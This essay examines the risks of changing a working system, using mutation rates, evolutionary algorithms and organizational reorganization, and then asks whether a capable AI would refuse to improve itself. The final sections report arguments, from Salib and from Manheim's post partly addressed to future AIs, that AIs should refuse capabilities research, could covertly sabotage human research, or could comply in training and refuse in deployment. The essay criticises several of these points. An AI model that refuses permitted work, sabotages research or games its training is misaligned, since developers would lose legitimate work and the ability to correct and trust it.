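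An experiment with *E. coli* bacteria fits the prediction that better-adapted organisms have fewer improvements available. *Evolutionary stalling and a limit on the power of natural selection* followed populations descended from six founders, which differed in how well their protein-building machinery worked. Populations from three of the founders gained an average of 0.8, 1.7 and 2.0 mutations specific to this machinery, and those from the other three gained none. Populations descended from fitter founders gained fewer of these mutations.

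Fisher's model is very simple, however. It has a single optimum, so it leaves out the possibility of a large jump reaching a better design that small steps would never find. And as *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution* points out, Fisher worked out how often a mutation of a given size helps, but not how often mutations of each size occur.

### Why middling steps do best

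Fisher's result seems to favour the smallest possible mutations. The geneticist Motoo Kimura pointed out that a helpful mutation begins in a single individual, which may die before passing it on. *Evolvability-enhancing mutations in the fitness landscapes of an RNA and a protein* gives his formula for the chance that a mutation spreads to the whole population:

chance of spreading = (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns))

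Here s is the mutation's fitness advantage and N is the effective population size. In a large population, a mutation with a 10% advantage has an 18% chance of spreading, but one with a 1% advantage has only a 2% chance, so most small improvements disappear.

The table combines the two effects, assuming a mutation's advantage is small and proportional to how much closer it brings the organism to the optimum.

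| Scaled size | Chance that a mutation helps | Chance that it helps and spreads, compared with the best size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 49.6% | 4% |
| 0.1 | 46% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 98% |
| 0.61 | 27% | 100% |
| 1 | 16% | 82% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 17% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 1% |

The best size is 0.61, at which nearly three-quarters of mutations are harmful. The exact size is not critical, since any size from 0.3 to 1 does at least about four-fifths as well.

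A developer with a fixed testing budget will also miss most tiny improvements, because confirming them takes so many comparisons. This is a reason to try somewhat larger changes, provided the harmful ones can be discarded.

### Eigen's error threshold

In 1971, the chemist Manfred Eigen studied what happens when copying errors are frequent. Let L be the number of letters in a genetic sequence and u the chance of miscopying each letter. Let σ (sigma, which has nothing to do with volatility here) be the number of offspring the fittest sequence leaves for each one left by the average of the others. A copy of the fittest sequence is perfect with probability (1 − u)^L, which is about e^(−uL). If errors never recreate the fittest sequence by accident, it persists only if

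σ × e^(−uL) > 1, or roughly u < ln(σ) / L

This limit, called the error threshold, is about 2.3% per letter for a sequence of 100 letters with a tenfold advantage. At an error rate of 1%, the fittest sequence eventually makes up 30% of the population. At 2% its share is under 4%, and at 3% it disappears.

The limit on the average number of errors per copy, uL, is ln(σ), whatever the sequence's length. A sequence with a tenfold advantage can withstand an average of 2.3 errors per copy, but one with a 1% advantage can withstand only one error per hundred copies. Because the limit applies to the whole copy, a sequence ten times as long needs copying ten times as accurate per letter. *Stochastic Simulations Suggest that HIV-1 Survives Close to Its Error Threshold* found nearly the same relationship with length in a simulation of HIV.

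A population can cross the threshold without going extinct. *Quasispecies Made Simple* (Bull, Meyers and Lachmann, 2005) explains why with two types of organism. Suppose the fitter type has three offspring and the sturdier type has two, but mutations spoil the fitter type's offspring twice as often. When mutations spoil half of the fitter type's offspring and a quarter of the sturdier type's, both have 1.5 unspoiled offspring. Above that mutation rate, the sturdier type takes over, but the population dies out only if the rate doubles. By analogy, a series of careless updates could replace an excellent but fragile program with a mediocre one that is hard to break, without ever causing a crash.

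The threshold also depends on the assumptions used to calculate it. *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics* points out that most studies of the threshold unrealistically assume that one sequence is fittest and that no mutation is lethal. Harmless mutations raise the threshold. It roughly doubles if half of all mutations make no difference, according to the formula in *Phenotypic error threshold; additivity and epistasis in RNA evolution*.

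### Mutation rates in microbes

Eigen's formula suggests that organisms with longer genomes should copy each letter more accurately, and they do. John Drake's *A constant rate of spontaneous mutation in DNA-based microbes* (1991) compared viruses, a bacterium and fungi whose genomes differed in size by a factor of about 6,500. Their mutation rates varied 16,000-fold per letter but only about 2.5-fold per genome, with an average of 0.0033 mutations per genome copy, or one in every 300 copies. *Rates of spontaneous mutation* (Drake, Charlesworth and colleagues, 1998) reports that RNA viruses mutate far more, about once per copy for those that burst the cells they infect.

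Later estimates vary more. *The properties of spontaneous mutations in the opportunistic pathogen Pseudomonas aeruginosa* puts that bacterium's mutation rate at about a sixth of Drake's average and lists estimates for other bacteria ranging from 0.0004 to 0.0034.

These figures may only be the lowest mutation rate that microbes can reach, not necessarily the best rate of change. Drake suggested that the rate reflects a balance between the harm mutations do and the burden of preventing them. *Evolution of a minimal cell* describes a rival theory, the drift-barrier hypothesis, in which natural selection keeps lowering the mutation rate until a further reduction would help so little that chance matters more. Under either explanation, a higher rate might produce faster improvement.

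Sprouffske, Aguilar-Rodríguez and colleagues tested this directly in *High mutation rates limit evolutionary adaptation in Escherichia coli* (2018). They engineered four strains whose mutation rates differed by a factor of more than 100, grew eight populations of each for 3,000 generations, and measured how much fitness, judged by growth rate, had increased.

| Mutation rate | Fitness gain after 1,000 generations | After 3,000 generations |
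|---|---|---|
| Small | −0.01 | 0.7 |
| Medium | 0.07 | 1.0 |
| Large | 0.40 | 1.1 |
| Extra large | 0.57 | 0.6 |

The populations with the highest rate were ahead after 1,000 generations but last after 3,000. Most of those that ended with low fitness had gained fitness and then lost it. A developer who stopped the experiment after 1,000 generations would have picked the rate that did worst by 3,000.

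The final differences are imprecise because each figure in the last column has a standard error of 0.2. The strain with the second-highest rate also started with much lower fitness than the others, so it may have had more room to improve. But that does not easily explain why the fastest-mutating populations declined. Their highest rate was only about one mutation per 28 copies, so a system can change too often even when most copies have no mutations.

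### Mutator lineages in Lenski's experiment

Richard Lenski's long-term evolution experiment (LTEE) has followed 12 populations of *E. coli* since 1988. According to the LTEE's *Changing Mutation Rates*, six had become "hypermutators" by 50,000 generations. Mutations had disabled genes that repair or protect DNA, which raised their mutation rates roughly 100-fold.

A hypermutator produces more damaged offspring, which lowers its fitness by about 1%. It can still take over because it is also much more likely to produce the next big improvement. Suppose one cell in 2,000 is a hypermutator and each is 100 times as likely as a normal cell to produce that improvement. The improvement then has a 5% chance of arising in a hypermutator, whose descendants will take over and inherit both the improvement and the high mutation rate. After 14 such improvements, the chance that at least one arose in a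 hypermutator is over 50%.

*Mutation rate dynamics in a bacterial population* (Wielgoss, Barrick and colleagues, 2012) describes one population in which a mutation raised the mutation rate about 150-fold. Two separate lineages later acquired mutations that cut the rate by 40–60%. By then the population was adapting more slowly, so avoiding harmful mutations mattered about as much as finding further improvements.

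This resembles the difference between A and B: a high rate of risky change helps when there is a lot to gain and becomes a burden as the possible gains shrink. But the high mutation rates spread because they were inherited along with a lucky improvement, not because they were best for the population. A self-improving system could acquire a reckless way of making changes in the same way. If the version that performs best also happens to make changes the most carelessly, selecting for performance also selects for carelessness.

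### Driving viruses extinct by mutation

Some antiviral drugs work at least partly by increasing a virus's mutation rate. *Theory of Lethal Mutagenesis for Viruses* (Bull, Sanjuán and Wilke, 2007) shows that a virus will die out if each of its genotypes produces, on average, less than one offspring that infects a new cell. If a virus would infect R new cells without mutations, and every mutation were lethal, it would die out above an average of ln(R) mutations per copy, or 4.6 when R is 100. Many real mutations are less harmful, and *Lethal mutagenesis and evolutionary epidemiology* estimates a threshold of around 15 mutations per copy from data on five virus species.

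In *RNA virus error catastrophe*, Crotty, Cameron and Andino (2001) treated poliovirus with the drug ribavirin. A 9.7-fold increase in mutations destroyed 99.3% of the virus's infectivity in a single round of infection. This is strong evidence that too many changes can wreck a working system, though the virus did not go extinct. *Lethal Mutagenesis of RNA Viruses and Approved Drugs with Antiviral Mutagenic Activity* lists other effects of ribavirin, so mutation may not explain all its benefits in patients.

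Viruses can also escape extinction. Poliovirus became resistant to ribavirin through a single change that made its copying enzyme more accurate, according to *Pushing viruses over the error threshold* on virology.ws. *Topology of evolving, mutagenized viral populations* describes a population of foot-and-mouth disease virus that resisted extinction even though its mutation frequency was 12 times that of an untreated population.

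T7 is a virus that infects bacteria. Researchers who had studied it for two decades predicted that a mutation-increasing drug would make it decline. But after 200 generations with the drug, it was replicating 90% faster than its ancestors, The New York Times (2010) reported. So although too much mutation can be fatal, even experts may not be able to predict how much is too much. A developer should not calculate a safe limit for an AI system and then operate just below it.

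### Step sizes in evolutionary algorithms

Evolutionary algorithms search for solutions by randomly changing existing ones and keeping the best results. When a solution is a string of L symbols, a common rule is to change each symbol with probability 1/L, which averages one change per string.

To see why, suppose a program has 100 on–off settings and 99 of them are right. If each setting flips with probability p, the chance of correcting the last one and leaving the rest alone is

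p × (1 − p)^99

The chance of success is highest at p = 1/100, where about one attempt in 270 succeeds. With an average of five changes per string, success takes about 3,200 attempts, because the changes usually break something that worked. With one change in every ten strings, it takes about 1,100, mainly because most attempts change nothing.

More frequent changes are better when fewer settings must stay the same. With only nine to preserve, the best value of p is 1/10. A system should therefore make fewer changes at a time as more of its parts depend on each other.

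Other algorithms adjust numbers instead of symbols and must set how far to move them at each step. Ingo Rechenberg's one-fifth success rule increases this step size if more than a fifth of recent changes were improvements and decreases it if fewer were. *Theory of Parameter Control for Discrete Black-Box Optimization* (2018) gives a version that multiplies the step size by a number F after a success and divides it by F^(1/4) after a failure, so one success and four failures leave it unchanged. With F at 1.5, a success raises the step size by 50% and a failure lowers it by about 10%.

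The rule comes from much the same geometry as Fisher's model. A search that keeps only improvements makes the most progress on average at a scaled size of 0.61, where 27% of changes succeed. Rechenberg also considered a search along a narrow corridor, where progress is greatest when about 18% of changes succeed. *Linear Convergence of Comparison-based Step-size Adaptive Randomized Search* (2013) describes one-fifth as a compromise between the two problems. In Fisher's model, a 20% success rate still gives 93% of the best possible progress.

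The rule is useful because it can be applied without knowing how far away the optimum is. *Optimal Parameter Choices Through Self-Adjustment* (2015) notes that the rule needs no knowledge of the particular problem and now controls other settings, such as how many offspring an algorithm produces. But under the rule, a failure is only a wasted attempt, so a system that risked ruin with each failure would be foolish to aim for an 80% failure rate.

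### A single system is not a population

Being a hypermutator lowers fitness by 1%, but the population has many other members, so most of its lineages survive. A single system with no spares would probably not survive a long series of changes that each carried a 1% risk of ruin. We also mainly see the lineages that survived, so evolution's long record of success is poor evidence that any one lineage was safe.

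Without selection, random changes make a system worse on average, even if none is fatal. In Fisher's model, a random change of size r moves a system at distance z from the optimum farther away by an average of r²/(2z). For the organism with 100 traits at a distance of 10, a step of 2 units increases the distance by about 0.2 on average. Smaller steps do less harm, but no step size makes the average change an improvement, so all progress depends on being able to reject harmful changes.

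An algorithm that keeps the parent until a child proves better therefore has no error threshold. Too many changes per copy will slow it down, as in the example with 100 settings, but it never loses the best version so far. Software developers can easily save the old version, which bacteria and viruses can't do.

This protection depends on judging the child correctly, so a less reliable test is a reason to take smaller steps. Suppose a test passes 90% of helpful changes and 10% of harmful ones, and the system permanently adopts whatever passes. In Fisher's model, the best scaled size then falls from 0.61 to 0.39, and changes larger than about 0.86 make the system worse on average. This assumes that the test is equally accurate for changes of every size, but in practice it would probably miss small effects more often.

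The analogy is too pessimistic in one respect, because engineers and AI systems do not usually make changes at random. Suppose a designer can aim within 60 degrees of the direct route to the optimum. From a distance of 10 units, the best step is then 5 units, which reduces the distance to at most 8.7. A random search with 100 traits would do best with steps of about 1.2 units, so the designer can take steps about four times as large, and this advantage grows with the number of traits. But if the designer misjudges the direction and takes that 5-unit step at right angles to the direct route, the distance increases to 11.2.

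Software also doesn't fit Fisher's assumption that a small change has a small effect. Deleting one character can stop a program from running, while rewriting a thousand lines may not change its behaviour at all. Developers who want to limit the size of a self-upgrade should measure how much it changes what the system does, since the number of lines or weights it alters may be a poor measure of the danger.

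## What reorganization does to an organization's chance of survival

Sociologists have studied how dangerous it is for companies and other organizations to change themselves. An organization resembles a single self-upgrading system more than a population of bacteria does, because an organization usually can't test a reorganization on a copy of itself and discard the copy if the change fails.

In 1984, Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued that an organization becomes more likely to fail when it changes its most basic features. Their structural inertia theory assumes that customers, investors and staff prefer organizations that perform reliably and can account for what they do. Organizations do both by repeating established routines, which are hard to change. Those without such routines tend to fail, so the survivors are mostly reliable and resistant to change.

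The theory applies only to changes in an organization's core. *Cascading Organizational Change* (Hannan, Pólos and Carroll, 2003) lists the four features that originally made up the core: the organization's mission, its form of authority and relationship with its members, its basic technology, and its general marketing strategy. Anything else, such as office layout, is peripheral. Changing the core should raise the mortality hazard, the rate at which organizations that are still operating fail.

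### Becoming a new organization again

New organizations often fail because their staff are still learning their jobs and customers don't yet trust them. A core change can put an old organization back in this position by making its routines and relationships useless. Its risk of failure then jumps toward that of a new organization and declines as the new routines settle.

Suppose an established organization has a hazard of 2% a year. A reorganization would eventually halve this to 1%, but the hazard first jumps to 12%, and the excess over 1% halves every two years. After t years it is

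hazard = 1% + 11% × 2^(−t/2)

The chance of surviving until a given date is e^(−H), where H is the total hazard accumulated by then.

| Years since the decision | Hazard if it reorganizes | Chance of surviving if it reorganizes | Chance of surviving if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 6.5% | 84% | 96% |
| 5 | 2.9% | 73% | 90% |
| 10 | 1.3% | 67% | 82% |
| 20 | 1.0% | 60% | 67% |
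| 30 | 1.0% | 54% | 55% |
| 40 | 1.0% | 49% | 45% |

If the organization survives the first seven years after reorganizing, it is safer than it was before. But it may fail during those years, so for almost 32 years its overall chance of survival is lower than if it had not reorganized. An owner who wants it to exist in 20 years should therefore refuse the reorganization, while one who wants it to exist in 50 years should accept. Reorganizing also raises its expected remaining life from 50 years to 74, but an owner who counts only the years of operation before some deadline gains nothing unless that deadline is at least 73 years away.

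The temporary part of the hazard adds up to 0.317, equivalent to a one-time risk of ruin of 1 − e^(−0.317), or 27%. This is just under System A's limit of 29.9%, so System A could accept it for the leap, but System B could not.

### Newspapers and savings and loans

The best-known test of the resetting idea is *Resetting The Clock* (1993), in which Terry Amburgey, Dawn Kelly and William Barnett studied 1,011 Finnish newspaper organizations over 193 years. They modelled how a change affected the rates of failure and further change. The risk of failure rose immediately after a change and then declined, as it would if the change had reset the clock.

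A change also made further changes of the same type more likely, and this effect too faded with time. So a newspaper was most likely to change again while it was still vulnerable from the last change. In the example above, an organization that reorganized every two years, returning to a 12% hazard each time, would have only a 41% chance of surviving ten years.

Other studies found no such danger. Heather Haveman's 1992 study of savings and loans, American lenders that specialised in home mortgages, did not find that change raised their failure rate, and some changes helped. Their industry was in severe upheaval, so keeping to the old business was risky too. That made a greater risk worth taking, as the threat of a rival's upgrade does for an AI system.

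*Governance Form and Organizational Adaptation* compares shareholder-owned savings and loans with mutual associations during the 1980s. The mutuals were slightly less prone to change, though they did change substantially, and they performed better overall. This is weak evidence for caution about change, because ownership may have affected performance in other ways.

Researchers now often distinguish the process effect of a change, the disruption from making it, from its content effect, the value of the new arrangement. In the example, the temporary hazard is the process effect and the eventual fall from 2% to 1% is the content effect. Researchers who measure only the sum of the two can find that change is harmful, harmless or helpful, depending on how good the new arrangements were.

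Hannan and colleagues seem generous in concluding that the evidence generally supports the theory's basic insights. Like Haveman's study, several from the 1980s found no increase in failures after change, and tests of the distinction between core and periphery have had mixed results. Hannan and colleagues now consider the restriction to four core features unfounded, and note that researchers have counted a very wide variety of features as core. If almost any feature can count as core, the theory is hard to disprove.

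### When failing organizations are the ones that change

A more serious problem is that organizations often reorganize because they are already failing. Suppose 80% of organizations are healthy, with a 2% chance of failing each year, and 20% are in trouble, with a 20% chance. Suppose also that 5% of the healthy ones and 40% of the troubled ones reorganize in one year, and that reorganizing has no effect on their survival.

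Of the organizations that reorganize, 14% fail within a year, compared with 4.5% of those that don't, because two-thirds of those that reorganize were already in trouble. A researcher who could not tell which organizations were in trouble might conclude that reorganizing tripled the risk of failure. Even if reorganizing halved the risk for troubled organizations, 7.3% of those that reorganized would fail, still more than the 4.5% of those that didn't.

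This bias can also produce the declining hazard that seems to show a reset. In the version where reorganizing has no effect, the troubled organizations fail first, so a growing share of the survivors are healthy. The failure rate among those that reorganized falls from 14% to 9.6% after five years and 5.7% after ten, though no organization has become safer. The pattern among the Finnish newspapers is therefore not enough to show that change caused the danger.

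If only healthy organizations have the resources to reorganize, the opposite bias can arise, and change looks safer than it is. Adjusting for size and age helps, but managers may know about problems that aren't in any record. The ideal study would randomly choose which of a group of similar organizations reorganize, but few owners would allow that. An outside shock like the one that hit the savings and loans is a partial substitute because it pushes both healthy and failing firms to change, but it also affects the survival of firms that don't change.

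So the evidence does not establish that changing the core usually makes an organization more likely to fail. The distinction between process and content effects still holds because it does not depend on these statistics. Even a good new arrangement can be dangerous to adopt, and the 2003 model by Hannan and colleagues describes one reason why.

### How one change forces others

In their model, an organization consists of units, some of which set rules that others must follow. When one unit changes, the units below it may no longer comply with the rules. They adjust, which may cause units further down to break the rules, and the cascade continues until every unit complies again.

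Let p be the probability that a change in one unit forces a change in a unit that it directly constrains. The expected number of further changes is

sum over k of [ p^k × (number of k-step chains starting from the first unit) ]

Suppose a head office changes its accounting system, and p is 50%. If it directly constrains a division and a factory that are otherwise unconnected, the expected number of further changes is 2p, or 1. If it constrains the division, which in turn constrains the factory, the number is p + p², or 0.75. If it constrains both and the division also constrains the factory, it is 2p + p², or 1.25. (Hannan and colleagues write at one point that the top unit is less central in the first structure than in the second, but their formula gives the opposite.)

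The organization's intricacy is the average of this number over all its units. Its viscosity is the average time a unit takes to adjust. Multiplying the two gives the expected total time that units spend reorganizing after a randomly chosen unit changes. The calendar time can be shorter because separate units can adjust at the same time, though each unit in a chain must wait for the one before it.

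Units that are busy reorganizing miss more opportunities, so the organization loses resources and becomes more likely to fail. Before Hewlett-Packard spun off Agilent Technologies, its chief executive warned the units involved to "keep the plane flying", referring to early pilots who crashed while trying to fix whatever had set off a cockpit alarm.

These results follow from the model's assumptions and are not findings about real companies. In the model, the hazard keeps rising until the cascade ends, because the organization is losing resources the whole time, whereas in the newspaper study it jumped at once and then declined. Both could be right if most cascades were short.

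Managers often underestimate cascades because they can't see how other units depend on one another, a problem known as structural opacity. Some dependencies are invisible to everyone. For example, people may forget a rule that applies only in unusual conditions until a change brings those conditions about.

Xerox reorganized its billing and its sales force at the same time in 1999. It merged 36 administrative centres into three and moved 15,000 sales staff from regional teams to teams that each served one industry. Billing errors multiplied, and sales staff spent much of their time sorting out problems instead of meeting their new customers. Sales fell, and within 18 months the company had ousted its new chief executive. New competition from Canon and Heidelberger also contributed, but observers generally agree that Xerox's managers had underestimated how difficult the reorganization would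 be.

General Motors is harder for the theory to explain. It adopted a decentralized structure in 1920, and according to Alfred Sloan, who later ran the company, nobody could have deduced from the plan which decisions would stay with the divisions. Changes to product policy, coordination and finance followed, yet the company came to dominate its industry. Hannan and colleagues suggest that it survived because its competitors were probably going through similar upheavals. That is plausible, but if any success can be attributed to rivals' troubles, no success can count as evidence against the theory.

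If change is this dangerous, organizations that avoid it should outlast the others. In *The evolution of inertia*, Hannan, Pólos and Carroll (2004) prove within their theory that median inertia rises over time in a closed population, one that no new organizations join. The effect is stronger when organizations are more intricate and opaque. In Lenski's bacteria, by contrast, lineages that changed more often took over because the few cells that changed for the better multiplied. Organizations in a closed population can only survive or fail, so even a very successful change does not produce more organizations like the one that made it.

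### Cascades and resets in software

Cascades apply to software at least as well as to companies. If a coding assistant changes the format of its search results, every tool that reads those results may need rewriting, and each rewrite can break something else. Code that handles rare errors, and so may not run for months, is a close equivalent of hidden rules.

Software can also have loops, in which two parts constrain each other and a change eventually comes back to where it started. Suppose each part directly constrains four others. By the same formula, one change then leads to an average of

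4p / (1 − 4p)

further changes, counting repeated changes to the same part separately. This is 4 if p is 20% and 24 if p is 24%. At 25% or above, the expected number is infinite. A developer who checked only the four parts directly affected would expect about one further change in each of the first two cases. Before a system rewrites one of its parts, it should therefore trace what depends on that part indirectly as well as directly, and where possible loosen those connections first.

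The losses organizations suffer during a reorganization mostly don't carry over to AI upgrades, because a developer can work through the whole cascade of changes on a copy while the old version continues to serve users. Xerox, by contrast, had to keep billing customers while it reorganized its billing. Some disruption remains if people or other programs rely on how the old version behaved, since nobody can repair those relationships on a copy.

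A new version of an AI system is also like a new organization in that its predecessor's safety record may no longer apply to it. Its risk of failure may fall as developers find and fix faults, but this only works for faults that leave the system repairable. A version that is waiting for a chance to pursue a different goal does not become safer by running for a year without incident.

Developers face the same statistical problem as the sociologists, because they tend to update faulty systems more often than reliable ones. Comparing the failure rates of updated and unchanged systems would therefore make updating look more dangerous than it is. But a developer with many copies of a system can choose at random which ones to update. If the copies operate independently, any later difference in failure rates between the updated and unchanged copies that is too large to be due to chance must come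 from the update.

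## Whether a capable AI would refuse to improve itself

Omohundro and Bostrom expected almost any capable AI to try to improve itself. Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that most AIs able to improve themselves would have good reason not to, because an improved system would threaten the original the way advanced AI threatens people.

Salib, a law professor, starts from the usual argument that a highly capable AI could threaten humans. It is hard to give an AI the goals one wants (the alignment problem). A highly capable AI can have almost any goal, and almost any goal gives it a reason to gather resources and avoid being shut down. These premises don't depend on who builds the AI, so they also apply when the builder is another AI. Salib imagines an AI that makes paper clips and builds a more powerful AI to collect steel. The steel collector starts dismantling the hardware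 its maker runs on, and when the maker tries to intervene, the steel collector destroys it.

### Why sharing an objective may not be enough

The paper-clip AI could instead give its successor its own objective function, the formula that scores an AI's performance in training. The formula is easy to copy, but training normally rewards an AI only for what it does itself. The successor would get credit only for the paper clips it made itself, so it would compete with the original for metal and probably win.

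Retraining avoids this problem because the same function scores the AI before and after, but it may still change what the AI cares about. In goal misgeneralization, an AI learns to pursue something that accompanied reward in training instead of what the function measures. Salib compares this to evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but left them caring about food and sex. He also describes an AI that researchers rewarded for opening chests, each of which needed a key, in training where keys were always scarce. When they later supplied twice as many keys as chests, the AI still collected every key before opening the last chest.

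Suppose an AI learned to value bending metal into paper clips, and retraining produces a version that values casting them instead, which is faster. The new version scores better on the objective function but fails by the original's standards. To prevent this, the original would have to find its real goal among billions of weights and pass it on, which nobody knows how to do. Salib concludes that AIs would find alignment about as hard as people do, and would do better not to create such a successor.

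That conclusion goes too far, because the argument shows that there is a risk of ruin but not that the risk is too high. If the leap had a 20% chance of changing the goal, System A should accept it, since its limit is 29.9%, but System B should refuse. The limits are higher if a successor with a slightly different goal would still do some good by the original's standards. If such a successor were worth 0.5 instead of 0, A's limit would be 60% and B's 3.8%.

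### Which ability comes first

Whether an AI refuses also depends on which abilities it has at the time. Salib considers three: improving itself, recognising the risk, and aligning a successor. These could emerge in six different orders.

| Order | What the AI does | Danger to people, by Salib's first estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement, risk, alignment | Improves until it sees the risk, then stops until it can align a successor | Moderate |
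| Improvement, alignment, risk | Improves without stopping | High |
| Risk, improvement, alignment | Waits until it can align a successor | Low |
| Risk, alignment, improvement | Waits until it can do both | Low |
| Alignment, risk, improvement | Improves as soon as it can | High |
| Alignment, improvement, risk | Improves as soon as it can | High |

He thinks the third order is by far the most likely, because easier problems usually get solved first. To recognise the risk, an AI only has to understand that it has goals and that a more capable system might not share them. To improve itself deliberately, it must also be good at AI research. Alignment is even harder, because there are many ways to build a more capable AI and few of them give it the right goal.

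Salib adds that the dangerous orderings would be less dangerous if they were likely. For them to be likely, alignment would have to be easier than improving AI. People can already improve AI, so they would probably solve alignment soon too. This argument assumes that alignment is equally hard for people and AIs. If an AI could align a successor to itself much more easily than people could align one to them, it could improve safely by its own standards before people had solved alignment.

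### The predicted plateau

Salib predicts from the third order that progress will level off for a time once AIs are about as capable as an average person, "at least if AIs have their way". People would then have a chance to solve alignment before the AIs did.

No such plateau had appeared by late 2026. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had sped up, and the use of AI in research may have been the main reason. The year's best-known delays, at OpenAI and Anthropic, happened because people decided on them, not because a model refused.

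This is not a clean test, because companies still decide whether to build the next model. Salib's argument is about AIs that pursue their own goals. He explicitly excludes tools that people use to improve AI, though he considers those tools a serious danger. Current models may also be worse than an average person at some tasks.

Salib treats understanding the risk as enough to make an AI hold back, but the evidence so far weakens that step in his argument. Events do seem to have followed the order he expected. GPT-4 could already explain why a misaligned successor would be dangerous to an AI, later models became much better at AI research, and alignment is still unsolved. Yet models that can explain the danger now do much of the work of building their successors. A language model can describe a risk without having any goal that the risk threatens.

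### Gans's AI that leaves its stronger offspring switched off

Gans (2018) had reached a similar result six years earlier with an economic model, in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*. In the model, any agent can take everything that weaker agents own. An AI that makes paper clips starts with no power and can improve only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals. It can gain power only through one that specialises in gaining power.

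An AI that specialized in gaining power would spend every resource it could get on becoming more powerful. It would be stronger than the paper-clip AI, so it would take the paper-clip AI's resources too, and nobody would make any paper clips. The paper-clip AI leaves this specialist off because it can then make at least some. It will still switch on AIs that do research, because they cannot seize anything and have the same reason not to switch on the specialist in power. So it keeps getting better at making paper clips but has to buy its materials, and people are no worse off.

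The paper-clip AI might try to program the specialist to hand over whatever it acquired. Gans answers that the specialist could never be certain it had enough power to do its job, so it would keep using resources to gain more power.

Salib considers the model's assumptions too strong, particularly that an AI can improve only by creating specialists and that it cannot solve alignment. The coding agents that rewrite their own harnesses are evidence against the first assumption, since each edits a copy of its own code. Gans accepts that his result fails if an AI can improve itself while staying committed to its original goal, and leaves open whether that is possible. His separation of research from power is also doubtful, because an AI that becomes better at programming, for example, will probably become better at breaking into other computers.

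The result also depends on the specialist being certain to take over. A paper-clip AI that values every extra paper clip equally has linear utility, so even a small chance that the specialist would stay loyal and vastly increase production could be worth the risk. Salib and Gans both use a paper-clip maximiser as their main example, but such an agent is one of the least likely to refuse a gamble.

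### Improvements that put the goal at less risk

A system can become more capable without retraining. It could move to faster chips or add better tools, such as a search engine. It could also make copies of itself that work on a single task, cannot make further copies, and shut down when they finish.

Salib replies that even these changes carry some risk. A mind running at enormous speed would face different choices and might develop different priorities. Building the chips might require a factory, which people would probably notice. Copies might compete if each one's goal referred to itself, as in "maximise the metal that I bend". Large groups, such as governments, also often do things their members did not intend. He accepts that some improvements are safer than others, but expects the safer ones to bring smaller gains.

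These points justify caution about extreme changes, such as a thousandfold increase in speed or a million permanent copies. They are much weaker reasons for caution about a chip that is 10% faster or a copy that runs for an hour. Small gains can also add up, and the system can learn something from each safe change about which changes preserve its goal.

Suppose safe improvements raised System A's chance of success from 70% to 90%. This higher adequacy would lower its limit on the leap's risk from 29.9% to 9.9%. A should then refuse the leap unless what it had learned had cut the risk from 20% to below 9.9%. Small steps could therefore lead a system to refuse a leap it would once have accepted, or make the leap safe enough to take.

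An AI may also have an advantage over people in aligning its successor. A commenter on David Manheim's post *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* points out that an AI might be able to study and rerun the process that created it. That process has already produced the AI's goal once, whatever the goal is, so a slightly modified version may well produce it again. Salib's example of bending and casting shows how this could fail, but not how often. So his claim that AIs and people face roughly the same difficulty is uncertain, and most of his prediction depends on it.

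### Whether AIs could refuse together

An AI might want to refuse but expect a rival to go ahead. As in the race models, that expectation can make a larger risk worth taking. Salib thinks AIs would find it easier than people to hold back together. They might be able to show one another their code, an AI could predict what an exact copy of itself would do, and at first only a few AIs would be capable of improving themselves. He suggests they might even stop people from building more capable AI, by corrupting data, adding bugs to code or damaging hardware.

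Salib acknowledges that showing code helps only if the other AI can understand it, but this is a bigger problem for his argument than he allows. If an AI can't find its own goal in its weights, it probably can't check a rival's intentions by reading the rival's weights either. Exact copies avoid this problem, but AIs from different companies aren't copies of each other. An AI that secretly sabotaged research to prevent a dangerous successor could also use the same methods against people trying to correct its faults.

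Manheim argues that AIs should refuse, whether or not they are likely to, and he writes partly for future AI systems that may read the post. He argues that a model working on its successor is building its replacement, which the company will shape to its own goals, and that the companies moving fastest will take the least care. Even an AI that does not mind being replaced should hesitate, he says, because unrestrained competition between AIs could be almost as bad for them as for people. He concludes that AIs should refuse all research on future systems except work that is purely about safety.

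He concedes that the argument may change nothing, because a company can keep retraining a model until it complies, and AIs may be no better than people at resisting local incentives. One commenter adds that an AI is under pressure to believe its alignment methods work, since that belief makes it more productive. Another replies that a model that can recognise training might comply during training and still refuse in real use.

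Training away refusals could also remove a useful warning. An AI researcher that concludes work should stop may have found a real danger. If a company treats this conclusion as a fault and corrects it, the AI will no longer object, but any danger will remain.

Commenters also describe tabletop exercises in which people played AIs and governments. In one, the misaligned AIs refused to improve rapidly because they did not expect to control the result. In another, an American AI stopped working on capabilities until its company put people the AI trusted in charge, though it was willing to sabotage China's progress. These games show what people expect AIs to do, which is weak evidence of what real AIs would do. Still, the second game illustrates how an AI could refuse in order to gain power.

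### The human case

People may one day face a similar choice about their own minds. In *Humanity's End* (2010), the philosopher Nicholas Agar considers uploading, which would replace a person's brain with a computer simulation of it. His argument resembles Pascal's wager. If computers can have minds, uploading might bring a longer life and greater intelligence. But the philosopher John Searle argued that running a program is not enough to make a computer think. If he is right, uploading would kill the person and leave a program that behaves like them.

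Agar thinks people should decline to upload. By the time uploading is possible, medicine may offer long and healthy biological lives, so people would gain relatively little by uploading and lose everything if it killed them. System B refuses for the same reason. If a biological life were worth 95% as much as a successful upload, the break-even risk of death would be 5%.

In *Searle's Wager* (2011), Neil Levy objects that Agar's argument treats any chance of death above zero as a reason to refuse uploading. That rule would also forbid crossing a road to reach a better restaurant. Levy also thinks uploading is less likely to mean death than Agar recognises. Agar later defended a more pessimistic view of both the chance of success and its benefits. Levy seems right about the general rule, but Agar's conclusion can still hold without it if the risk is above 5% or so. Asking an upload wouldn't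 settle whether the person survived, because it would claim to be the same person either way. An AI has the same problem with a successor that claims to share its goal.

An AI might also refuse because it is biased towards the status quo. In *The Reversal Test* (2006), Bostrom and Toby Ord propose a test for this bias. Someone who thinks it would be bad to raise human intelligence should consider whether it would also be bad to lower it. If both seem bad, they need to explain why the present level is best. If they can't, they may prefer it only because it is the present level.

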